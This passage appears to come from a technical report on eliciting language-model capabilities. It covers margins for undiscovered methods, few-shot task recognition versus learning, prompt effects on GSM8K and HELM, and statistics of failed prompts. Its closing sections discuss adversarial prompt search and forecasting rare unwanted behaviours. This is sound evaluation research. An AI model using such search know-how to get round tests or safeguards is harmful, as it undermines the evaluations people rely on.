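Critics of margins argue that undiscovered methods are a harder problem than overlooked settings. A margin based on past gains assumes that future methods will resemble past ones, but *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release. The gains from chain of thought would have exceeded many margins set before researchers discovered it. On Web of Lies, PaLM's answer-only scores stayed at the level of guessing however large the model was, so no one could have used that curve to estimate a finite compute-equivalent gain from written reasoning.

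Gains from different methods can also combine. If three methods each gave a fivefold gain and their effects multiplied, the total gain would be 125-fold, far beyond a margin of 20. Davidson and colleagues expect researchers to keep finding and combining methods, but think it is unclear how much improvement the combinations can provide or how the gains change as models grow.

Suppose a tester sets the margin at the largest gain from fourteen past methods, and the gains from new methods are random draws from the same distribution. The chance that the next method exceeds the margin is 1 in 15, or about 7%. The chance that at least one of the next five does is 5/19, or about 26%. Critics argue that future methods may not resemble past ones, but even if they do, the margin has a sizable chance of failing within a few inventions.

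Defenders can answer by putting a date on the claim. A bound that covers only methods known in October 2026 doesn't depend on guesses about later ones, and testers can repeat the evaluation when a new method appears. This works fairly well for a model that stays on a company's servers, because the company can add protections or withdraw the model. Even if no new method appears, testers need to repeat the evaluation of such a model if computing gets cheaper, because the same budget then pays for more attempts and longer training runs.

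If a developer releases a model's weights, people will still have the model after a dated bound expires. The developer can't recall the copies, so the margin has to cover every method that people will later apply to them. Checking projections against later performance, as METR proposes, would show how often past margins held. This is probably the best evidence anyone could collect about how large the next margin should be, but a failed check would come too late to help with a model already released.

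## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or point to one already learned

A low few-shot score can understate what a model can do, and the margin to allow for this depends partly on whether the model uses the examples in the prompt to recognize a task from its training (task recognition) or to learn a new one (task learning). If it is mostly recognizing a task, a low score may mean only that the examples pointed to the wrong task or to none, and a high score is little evidence that the model could learn a task it had never seen. If it is learning a new task, failure with five examples may just mean that it needed more.

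The view that few-shot scores track what a model can do relies on examples both pointing to tasks the model has already learned and teaching it new ones. It holds that a handful of examples makes the task clear, which is a claim about recognizing a learned task. It also holds that a long prompt approaches fine-tuning, which would require the model to learn from the examples, and the approximation proofs try to establish this claim. People who hold that a failure can't show an ability is absent are usually thinking of recognition.

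### Labels chosen by coin toss

If a tester labels sixteen film reviews in a prompt "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin, the labels carry no information about which reviews are positive. A model that could learn the task only from the examples would then do no better than chance, while one that used them only to recognize that the task was to judge sentiment would do about as well as it does with correct labels.

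In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. They tested six models, including GPT-3, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

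Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated text collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the tester compared the labels' probabilities in the usual way. Examples without labels helped little or not at all. The examples seem to have conveyed mainly what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

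Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, these models did not learn new tasks from their prompts. They add that in-context learning may therefore fail on any task where the model didn't already capture that link in training.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averages over datasets had hidden large effects. On a set of hate speech questions, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 80 points higher with every label correct than with every label wrong. They also fitted a straight line to the results on 17 datasets:

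accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)

In their set-up β₁ averaged 0.309, so going from all correct labels to half correct would lower performance by about 15 points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Part of the disagreement arises because many of the earlier results used channel scoring, which compares how probable the review is given each label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

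They also proposed a ratio for how much of the examples' benefit depends on the labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

If those three scores are 80, 75 and 60, the ratio is 5/20, so a quarter of the benefit comes from the labels and the rest from everything else in the examples.

The model did poorly on the datasets with the lowest β₁, even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't lower a score that is already near chance, so a score that stays the same when the labels are wrong doesn't always show that the model recognized a task it had already learned.

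Random labels and wrong labels also test different things. Random labels carry no information, but labels that are all wrong define the opposite task, so a model that learned from them would score near zero. The 80-point gap is therefore evidence that GPT-J learned something from the pairs. The gap may overstate how much it learned, however. If one label is more common in the dataset, flipping every label also changes which label is more common in the prompt, and majority label bias would then widen the gap.

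### Flipped labels and meaningless ones

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt to see when the examples would override what a model had learned in training. They tested five model families on up to seven tasks, with 16 examples per class, and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that gets 80% right with ordinary labels should therefore get 20% right with flipped ones if it follows the examples completely.

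Even with every label in the examples flipped, the original GPT-3 models' scores fell no lower than about chance. The scores of text-davinci-002, a later post-trained OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Most of the tasks had two possible answers, so it must have been giving the flipped answer more than three-quarters of the time. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels also usually made LLaMA and Falcon, two families of open models, significantly worse at tasks they could otherwise do.

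In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out from the examples which word went with which kind of review. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored around chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

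Post-training had opposite effects on the two tests. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, learned "foo" and "bar" better than base PaLM, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But with all the labels flipped, no version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance, whereas base PaLM scored as low as 31%. A tester who used only flipped labels would have concluded that Flan-PaLM was worse at learning from examples. The "foo" and "bar" results suggest that it could learn the mapping but was less inclined to contradict the words' ordinary meaning.

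### Separating recognition from learning

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) combined these ideas in one design. The table shows how the examples would look with two short reviews, "A joy to watch" and "Dull and far too long".

| Condition | Labels for the two reviews | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | positive, negative | Recognition and learning |
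| Random labels | negative, negative | Recognition |
| Abstract labels | 1, 0 | Learning |

In the abstract condition, they also removed any description of the task. They drew a new pairing of numbers and classes for each prompt because they had found that models already associate "0" with negative answers.

They ran all three conditions on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labeled examples. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true ones.

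So task recognition appears early and soon stops improving, while task learning needs a large model and more examples. This explains much of the earlier dispute, since most of the tests with random labels used 16 examples and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

The abstract condition requires less learning than its name suggests, though. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to work out which of the two groups is labeled "1". Pan and colleagues concede that large models may be mapping the new labels to concepts from training, which would make the models' task learning an advanced form of recognition. Their results fit this reading, because scores with abstract labels rose more slowly on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

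### When a plus b becomes a plus b plus one

An altered sum shows both processes in one model. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 examples in which the answer was always one more than the sum of two two-digit numbers. A question mark in brackets stood for the operation:

```
73(?)80=154
59(?)22=82
54(?)97=
```

GPT-4 answered 151, the ordinary sum, although both examples followed a different rule, which gives 152. This table converts the published error rates into the share of answers that matched each rule.

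| Examples in the prompt | Answered a + b | Answered a + b + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Without examples, GPT-4 often replied that it couldn't know which operation the symbol meant. One or two examples suggested addition, and most answers were then ordinary sums. Between four and eight examples, answers that followed the altered rule became more common than ordinary sums.

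A tester who stopped at two examples would have measured 4.1% on the altered rule and missed the target by 79 points. The examples were correct and GPT-4 could follow the rule, but the first examples had brought out a more familiar skill that was almost right. But the new rule is just addition followed by adding one, so the experiment shows GPT-4 slightly changing a skill it already had, which is much less than learning an unfamiliar one.

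A model's score can also fall before it rises as examples are added, because the model recognizes the wrong task. Lin and Lee give a prompt with the English question "What is the color of apple?", its Korean translation, and then the same question about a banana in English. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. They suggest a similar explanation for GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA with one example.

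### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe what the model does as inference about a hidden concept. A concept is whatever the examples have in common, such as a topic, a format or a rule. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) illustrates it with the prompt "Cats are animals, pineapples are plants, mushrooms are", where the concept is biological classification and the right continuation is "fungi". A model that doesn't know the concept for certain should average over all the candidates:

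p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is what each concept predicts, and the second is how probable the concept is given the prompt. If more examples concentrate that probability on one concept, the model predicts as though someone had told it the task.

Bayes' rule gives that second factor:

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(concept) × p(prompt | concept)

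Here p(concept) is the prior, which depends on how common the concept was in the training text. Take a common task A and a rare task B, and suppose that each example is r times as probable under B as under A. After k independent examples,

odds of B against A = (prior odds of B against A) × rᵏ

so B becomes the more probable task once k exceeds log(prior odds of A against B) / log r. If A was a thousand times as common in training and r is 2, that takes about ten examples. If A was a million times as common, it takes about twenty. Clearer examples, with r equal to 10, would reduce these numbers to about three and six. A five-shot test can thus fail on a rare task that the model learned perfectly well, simply because five examples aren't enough evidence against a more common one.

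A reasoner who assumed that the examples followed ordinary addition without error would reject that assumption after one altered sum. GPT-4's behavior fits the formula only if ordinary addition allows for an occasional error in the examples, which keeps r finite, and even then the fit is rough. Between two and four examples, the ratio of altered answers to ordinary ones grew by a factor of about 3.5 per example. At that rate, ordinary sums would have nearly disappeared with sixteen examples, but they still made up 14.9% of the answers. These figures are shares of answers over many prompts, not GPT-4's own probabilities, so they are only a loose check, but they suggest that GPT-4 used the later examples less efficiently than an ideal reasoner would.

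The account in its simplest form has no room for a task absent from training. Such a task has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence leaves zero. Lin and Lee avoid this by grouping similar tasks and letting each group vary around a center. Examples then do two things. They change the weight on each group, which corresponds to recognition, and they move the center of each group toward the task in the prompt, which corresponds to learning. In the simplest case of their model, where the task is a single number w and each input is 1 or −1, the second effect is

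new center = (w₀ + kδŵ) / (1 + kδ)

where w₀ is the center from training, ŵ is the value that the k examples suggest, and δ is larger when tasks in the group varied more in training. With w₀ = 1, ŵ = 2 and δ = 0.25, four examples move the center to 1.5 and sixteen move it to 1.8. Under their assumptions, the change in weights dominates at first and the movement of the centers takes over later.

This led Lin and Lee to predict that random labels would do more harm as their number grew, because the model would start to learn from the noise. They extended the random-label experiment beyond 32 examples, using GPT-4 and open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Errors with random labels did begin to climb well before errors with true labels. The small effect of random labels in 2022 was therefore partly due to short prompts. The mathematics describes linear functions with tidy random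 noise, and Lin and Lee acknowledge that real training text is much messier.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that use the examples. Most of this work concerns attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a made-up name such as "Zorblat Quine" appears once in a prompt, the head makes "Quine" more likely when "Zorblat" appears again. In a few-shot prompt, a similar operation could copy the label of a matching example.

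A function vector, or task vector, is a pattern of activity inside the model that compactly encodes the task. To test for one, researchers run the model on a prompt with examples, record its internal state at the last position, and insert that state into a run without examples. If the model then does the task, the state must contain most of what the examples contributed.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested whether an internal state recorded from LLaMA-7B could replace the examples in a prompt. When the task was to name a country's capital, a state recorded after three or more examples worked about as well as the examples themselves. It did not work for a rule that nobody could infer from one example, which labels strings of six or more characters 1 and shorter ones 0. With strings made only of the letters a and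 b, where guessing gives 50%, the model scored 78% from real examples and at most 61% from a single inserted state. Inserting a separate state for each example's answer gave 66%.

The same ordering held on most of their other rules, but on one about single digits, an averaged task vector did slightly better than the separate states. This suggests that a model can represent a familiar task in one compact code, while its representation of a rule that depends on several examples stays spread across those examples. The evidence comes from one model released in 2023 and a handful of tasks.

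*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the prompt, with function-vector heads, which produce a compact code for the task, by disabling each kind in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The result counts against the idea that few-shot prompting is mostly copying. It is weaker evidence that models recognize a task they already know rather than learn it from the examples, since a compact code could also represent a task that the model has just worked out.

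Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked for recognition more directly. They translated the model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of words and recorded the rank of a word that names the task. Their measure is the highest 1/rank across layers, so it equals 1 if the word ranks first at any layer and 0.02 if its best rank is fiftieth. After the examples "France, Paris" and "Germany, Berlin", the word "capital" reached first place. When they replaced the two cities with "bar" and "foo", the measure dropped to about 0.

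On two datasets, one on types of question and one on emotions in conversation, the tested models did not recognize the task by this measure even when all the examples were correct. They copied the label of an example similar to the test item if the prompt contained one, and otherwise tended to repeat the first example's label. A low score on such a dataset could be a failure of access, because correct examples did not elicit the task in any form the measure could detect. The models may also have represented the task in a way that no single word captures, in which case the measure would miss it.

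### Learning from many examples

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) reports a large set of experiments in which accuracy depended less on the model, the style of the prompt and the choice of examples as the number of examples grew. This partly supports the view that models learn a task from the prompt when given enough examples. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but generalizes to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. Accuracy differed a good deal between formally similar tasks, so a score on one is a poor guide to the score on another.

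*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) examined which parts of a rule a model picks up. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and a hidden rule used at most four of them. A rule might require the second attribute to be low and the fifth to be high. Four open models saw 100 or 200 labeled examples, chosen so that only one rule of the permitted kind fitted them all. An ideal learner would therefore have made no mistakes.

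The models predicted the labels of new items with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When Liu and colleagues asked them to state the rule and then applied it to the same items, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. No model listed exactly the right attributes. On average they named 6.6 to 7.5, nearly all the attributes. For rules that combined conditions with "or", Mistral-Small-24B recovered the rule every time when it was given the right attributes and their permitted values, but only 16% of the time when one unnecessary value was added to each attribute.

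The poor statements don't prove that the predictions came from something other than the rule, since people often classify things well without being able to explain how. The prediction scores are more useful. Because the examples left no ambiguity, the missing 17 to 33 points must come from imperfect use of the prompt, which is the decoding loss that Chlon and Huang measured in other settings. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to state such rules and to predict labels. Its accuracy on new rules of the same type rose from 64% to 98%, so a prompt with far more examples than an ordinary few-shot test had left accuracy far below what the network could reach with training.

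### Consequences for the bounds

A few-shot success is still a lower bound on how well the model does that task under that prompt, whether it recognized the task or learned it. A good score with random labels is also a lower bound on a skill the model brought from training, while a good score with abstract labels is a lower bound on what it can learn from that many examples, at least when the underlying distinction is familiar. An ordinary few-shot score mixes the two, so it bounds neither separately. Testing whether a model could learn an unfamiliar procedure from a manual in its prompt requires a task where recognition can't help.

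A claimed upper bound should state the number of examples used. If the score is still rising at the largest number tried, as it was for GPT-4's altered sums at two and four examples, the tester has not found a limit. A flat curve doesn't establish a limit either. Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight examples, as expected if the model is recognizing a task it has already learned, because further examples only confirm the task it has identified. If it has identified the wrong task, the score may stay low and flat for a while and then rise with more examples, or rise at once under a different prompt.

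If a model scores near chance with true, random and abstract labels, even with 200 examples, then neither recognition nor learning is working under that prompt. This is better evidence of inability than the five-shot score alone. If a model does well with abstract labels but badly with ordinary ones, the examples probably conflict with its training, and its low score shouldn't count as a limit on what it can do.

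### An experiment with known training data

These tests can't fully separate learning from recognition, because nobody knows everything that was in the training text, and a rule that looks new to the tester may have appeared there many times. To settle the question, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text in which they control how often a task appears. The task might appear in one document per thousand for one model, in one per hundred thousand for another, and in none for a third. The researchers would then test each model with true, random and abstract labels, using zero to several hundred examples.

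If examples only point to stored tasks, the third model should stay at chance however many it gets, but if models can learn from examples, it should improve, though only after more examples than the others need. Under the Bayesian formula, making the task a hundred times rarer should add log(100)/log r to the number of examples needed, which is about seven if r is 2. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether larger models learn more from their prompts or have just stored more rare tasks, which existing comparisons between sizes can't distinguish.

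Lin and Lee did something similar on a small scale. They trained a ten-layer transformer on number sequences from known groups of tasks, and its predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, though the match weakened as they added groups and dimensions. Doing this with language would be expensive, and the hardest part would be deciding what to remove from the training data. A model trained on addition and counting has all the parts of the rule a + b + 1, even if it has never seen that rule. The researchers would have to remove some of those parts too, and a model that had never seen addition would be an odd substitute for the models people want to test.

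## How far other prompts can raise the score

Someone testing a finished model can change the prompt, though not the training data, and see how many points that adds. Arithmetic word problems are a good example because Pushkin and colleagues gave the same problems to three models under many different prompts.

### The same problems under different prompts

The three models date from 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters. Mistral tuned Mathstral-7B for multi-step mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general models; Qwen does well on reasoning tests, and Llama has no special training for reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues tested them on GSM8K with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen examples, and averaged each result over ten runs.

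Some of the examples were solutions from the dataset, and others were the model's own solutions to training problems, kept only if the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In every row except the first, the figure is the score after the model restated its final answer as a single number, or the best score from either scoring method.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
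|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset example, scored by the dataset's answer marker | 60.8 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| One dataset example, answer restated | 72.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Best result with dataset examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question, with "Let's think step by step" opening the answer | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Best result with the model's own step-by-step solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

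Qwen's first two scores differ only in how the testers extracted the answers. Removing the example and opening the answer with "Let's think step by step" added another four points.

Answer extraction can't explain Mathstral's results. When it restated its answers, fewer than 1% were invalid, yet no number of dataset examples raised its score above 74.2%. It scored 83.8% with the question alone. With the step-by-step opening, it scored nine points above its developer's published figure of 77.1%, which Pushkin and colleagues couldn't reproduce. A tester who used only dataset examples would have counted almost twice as many failures as the model made with its best prompt.

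Llama, by contrast, often stated an answer before doing any working when given the question alone. On one problem it began with a wrong answer, reached the right one partway through, and then returned to the wrong one. A single dataset example raised its score by almost eleven points. But it scored slightly higher with the step-by-step opening than with any number of dataset examples, so the examples seem to have helped mostly by getting Llama to work through the problem before answering.

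The marker rule also makes extra examples look more useful than they are, because Qwen learns the format from them. While its score under that rule rose, its score with restated answers fell from 86.9% with one example to 84.5% with sixteen, so it was solving slightly fewer problems.

A direct instruction about the format can also make a model solve fewer problems. With one dataset example, the instruction made Qwen's answers easy to read and raised its score under the marker rule to 83.3%, but its score with restated answers dropped from 86.9% to 83.4%.

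Mathstral's results show that a score can level off under many prompts without reaching its upper bound. With restated answers, Mathstral scored between 72.0% and 74.2% regardless of the number of dataset examples, with or without the format instruction. These scores were the limit only for prompts that included dataset examples.

### Why correct examples can lower a score

Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a tradeoff between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model toward writing out its reasoning, but they also push it to copy someone else's style, follow a format and take in irrelevant context. If the model already reasons step by step, the examples distract it without helping it much.

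The results with self-written examples fit this explanation. Examples that a model wrote itself should distract it less because they are in its usual style. With them, Mathstral scored up to 85.5%, eleven points above its best score with dataset examples. For Qwen and Llama, self-written step-by-step examples did better than any prompt without examples. So the format of an example matters, as well as whether the prompt contains one.

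Lu and colleagues had already found large effects from the order of the examples, and Reynolds and McDonell from the layout of the prompt.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covered more models, including Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. All the prompts asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that widely used testing programs ignored the box and took the last number in the response as the answer, so they marked many correct answers wrong. Examples seemed to help under this scoring rule because they taught the models to finish with the answer.

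Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of the few-shot examples with "xxx". When they blanked out the questions and the working but kept the phrase "So the answer is", the examples still gave some of their benefit. When they blanked out that phrase too, scores fell to the level reached without examples. After they corrected the scoring, the stronger models usually did as well or better without examples, even when the researchers used established methods to choose helpful examples.

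The older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B still improved a good deal with examples under the corrected scoring, as did the small Llama-3.2-1B. Few-shot prompts probably became standard because they were a good way to test the models of the time. These results also mean that comparing an old model with a new one under the same few-shot prompt may understate the progress between them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely affected Qwen2.5-72B, which supports this conclusion. But their error counts suggest that examples do affect what a model writes. Llama-3.1-8B got almost the same number of GSM8K problems wrong with no examples as with eight, yet only about half were the same problems. It got 91 wrong under both prompts, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them.

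On those counts, the model scored about 86% under each prompt. It got only 91 of the 1,319 problems wrong under both, so someone who could tell which of its two answers was right would have scored 93%. Two prompts with equal scores can therefore produce a higher score together, at least for a user who can check answers. Some of the disagreement between the prompts may be chance, since even a trivial change in a prompt can lead to a different solution. But a model that completely ignored its examples would have made the same errors with them as without them.

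### Where examples still help

Most of this evidence comes from school mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. Classification is different because the examples can show how the people who labeled the dataset distinguished, for instance, irony from plain complaint.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none on five classification tasks. With four examples, GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025, improved in every comparison, by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained more than eleven points on irony and sarcasm, but lost three on classifying questions by type when it had to answer directly.

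Scores depended on how the model reasoned as well as on whether it had examples. The table shows macro-F1 for Qwen3-8B on two of the tasks. F1 measures how well a model finds the items in a class without wrongly including others, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across classes. On the sarcasm task, which has two classes, a program that always gave the same answer would score at most 50.

| Prompting method | Sarcasm | Types of question |
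|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 32.0 | 81.8 |
| Direct answer, four examples | 42.3 | 78.3 |
| Step by step, no examples | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| Step by step, four examples | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Tree of thought, no examples | 67.7 | 54.1 |

Tree-of-thought prompting has the model explore several branching lines of reasoning and answer from the most promising one. It was the best method in the table on the sarcasm task and by far the worst on the question-type task. A tester who picked the best method for one task and used it on both would have badly underestimated the model on the other.

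GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to the prompt. Its average accuracy over the five tasks ranged from 88.3% to 90.4% across seven prompting methods that used no examples. This suggests that untried prompts may add little to a strong model's score on short classification tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses show that this conclusion can't be extended to longer tasks.

Examples can also be essential for a task with only one right answer. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers on short fragments of reasoning chains mixed with irrelevant letters, but never on a whole chain. A chain might set A to 100, make B one more than A, and make C depend on B.

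When Yin and Wang asked for a whole chain without giving an example, the models almost never listed the letters in the right order, though they calculated each value correctly when given the steps before it. One example of a complete chain sharply raised the share of chains they got entirely right, so the prompt without examples had failed to reveal that they could combine the steps. Further examples left that share unchanged or lowered it.

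The example revealed the order of the letters, which arguably gave away part of the answer. The models still had to copy an order they had never seen in training and work out new values for it. Networks with a single layer failed to copy the order even with examples. This failure is good evidence of a real limit, because the same kind of prompt worked on networks with more layers.

Replacing every few-shot test with a zero-shot one would fix Mathstral's score but understate scores where examples help. A tester looking for a model's best score has to try both kinds of prompt.

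### Letting a program search for prompts

Trying prompts by hand is slow, and the tester may not think of the best one. Prompt optimization uses a program to generate candidate prompts, score them on questions set aside for the purpose, and keep the best.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, applied this to HELM, a public framework for comparing models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all from 2024 or early 2025, on seven benchmarks. HELM's usual prompt in these tests had no examples and didn't ask for reasoning, so the study measures how much a fixed prompt understates what models can do, but not how much a few-shot prompt does.

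The researchers used DSPy, a programming framework for building and tuning prompts. One of its optimizers has the model answer training questions, keeps the successful answers as possible examples, and tries random sets of up to three. A second optimizer also writes new instructions and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. For a medical calculation task, the second optimizer wrote an instruction describing a busy emergency room where a patient's life might depend on the model's accuracy.

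Compared with HELM's prompt, the methods that asked for reasoning raised scores by about four percentage points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from the request for reasoning, as the averages over models and benchmarks show:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.6% |
| DSPy's layout, no reasoning requested | 64.9% |
| DSPy's layout, reasoning requested | 68.5% |
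| Optimized prompts | 68.6% |

The optimizers' prompts scored a tenth of a point higher than a simple request for reasoning and were about 1,500 tokens longer. o3-mini, which had already been trained to reason, got its best average from DSPy's layout without the request for reasoning. This agrees with Mathstral's results, where the examples mostly hindered the model.

Rankings also changed when Aali and colleagues compared each model's best score under any of the prompts, with two models switching places on three of the seven benchmarks. On medical calculations, Claude scored 21.0% and o3-mini 34.0% with HELM's prompt, but their best scores were 35.3% and 34.7%. A tester using only HELM's prompt would have concluded that Claude was much worse at these calculations, though it did about as well as o3-mini when a prompt let it work through them.

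The reversals are less impressive than this thirteen-point change. The final difference of 0.6 points on medical calculations is well within the margin of error of about three points for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the two models were too close at the start to say which was ahead. GSM8K is the clearest reversal, since GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini to more than six points ahead.

The best score that Aali and colleagues report, which they call a ceiling, is another lower bound on what a model can do, because it covers only the prompts they tried. It may also be slightly too high, since they picked the winning method by its score on the test questions.

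Further changes to the prompt might make little difference. Suppose that a prompt affects the answer only by changing the reasoning that comes before it. Let D be the total variation distance between the distributions of reasoning that a model produces under two prompts. Switching from one prompt to the other can then change the probability of any answer by at most D. If the leading answer is ahead of the next by more than 2D, it stays ahead, because it can lose at most D and any other answer can gain at most D.

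For example, if a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the next 20%, the margin is 50 points. The new prompt would have to shift the reasoning by a distance of at least 0.25 to change the model's preferred answer. A small change in wording might easily shift it by less.

The argument explains why scores might level off among similar prompts, but it doesn't limit how high the score could go with other prompts. A prompt that led to completely different reasoning would have a large D, and the inequality would then allow any answer. The first assumption can also fail, since a model may reach the right answer in its reasoning but misreport it because the prompt required an awkward format.

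### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a tester has tried hundreds of prompts without success and wants to know whether the next one might work. The tester can use statistics to get an exact answer if they chose those prompts at random from a well-defined set and each prompt clearly either works or doesn't.

Let θ be the share of prompts in the set that work. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all fail is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The largest θ that would still leave at least a 5% chance of so many failures satisfies

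(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 failures, θ is about 1%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such prompts work.

This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because other people can try more prompts. If 1% of prompts work, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

After a test with 300 failures and no successes, someone who makes 500 attempts could still be almost certain to succeed at least once. Even another 300 attempts could have a 95% chance of producing a success.

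The 99.3% is a worst case. If the tester starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of no success in N further attempts after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). For 300 failures and 500 further attempts, this gives a 62% chance of at least one success. A tester with good reason to expect a low θ would estimate a lower chance, but that reason must come from evidence other than the 300 failures.

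Lowering the worst case for 500 attempts to 5% requires showing that θ is at most about 0.01%, which takes roughly 29,000 failed attempts. In general, the tester has to make about 58 times as many attempts as the people the bound is meant to cover will make. This may be practical for a short question with an automatic scorer, but hardly for an agent task that takes hours.

The calculation also doesn't cover prompts outside the set a tester samples from. If the tester drew 300 sets of GSM8K examples and checked whether any of them got Mathstral above 80%, probably none would, judging by its averages with dataset examples. The tester could then correctly report that fewer than 1% of such prompts reach 80%, even though a prompt with no examples scores 83.8%.

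Adversarial search looks outside the set of prompts a tester would sample from, and it can use the result of each attempt to choose the next, so its attempts aren't random draws. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens. Even if only one in a trillion worked, that would be about 10⁸² prompts. A random sample would almost certainly miss them all, but a search guided by near misses might find one.

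### Why more of the same adds little

One argument that the tester has nearly reached the limit is that the gains from trying more prompts shrink quickly. If the scores of similar prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 prompts should be about 3 points above the average. The best of 100 should be about 5 points above it and the best of 1,000 about 6.5, so the last 900 prompts add only about 1.5 points.

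This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of further rewording, and the small gain from DSPy's optimizers is consistent with it. But it assumes that scores stay normally distributed far from the average, where the tester has the fewest results. It also assumes that the new prompts are like the old ones. Asking for reasoning gave HELM's models a gain that a tester would not have predicted from more samples of the old prompt, as it had for PaLM on BIG-Bench Hard.

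Forecasters may therefore need to make two separate predictions. The spread of existing results can help them predict the best result from more prompts of a known kind. For the gain from a new kind of prompt, the best guide is probably how much earlier new kinds raised scores.

### Forecasting rare successes

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how probable a successful response to each prompt is, even if none appears. This "elicitation probability" distinguishes a prompt that nearly worked from one that had no chance, while a count of failures treats them the same. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses, or calculate the probability of one particular response directly from the model's token probabilities.

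Their purpose was to predict unwanted behavior in models that receive far more requests in use than in testing. The method estimates the highest elicitation probability among a large number of prompts from the highest few in a small sample. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
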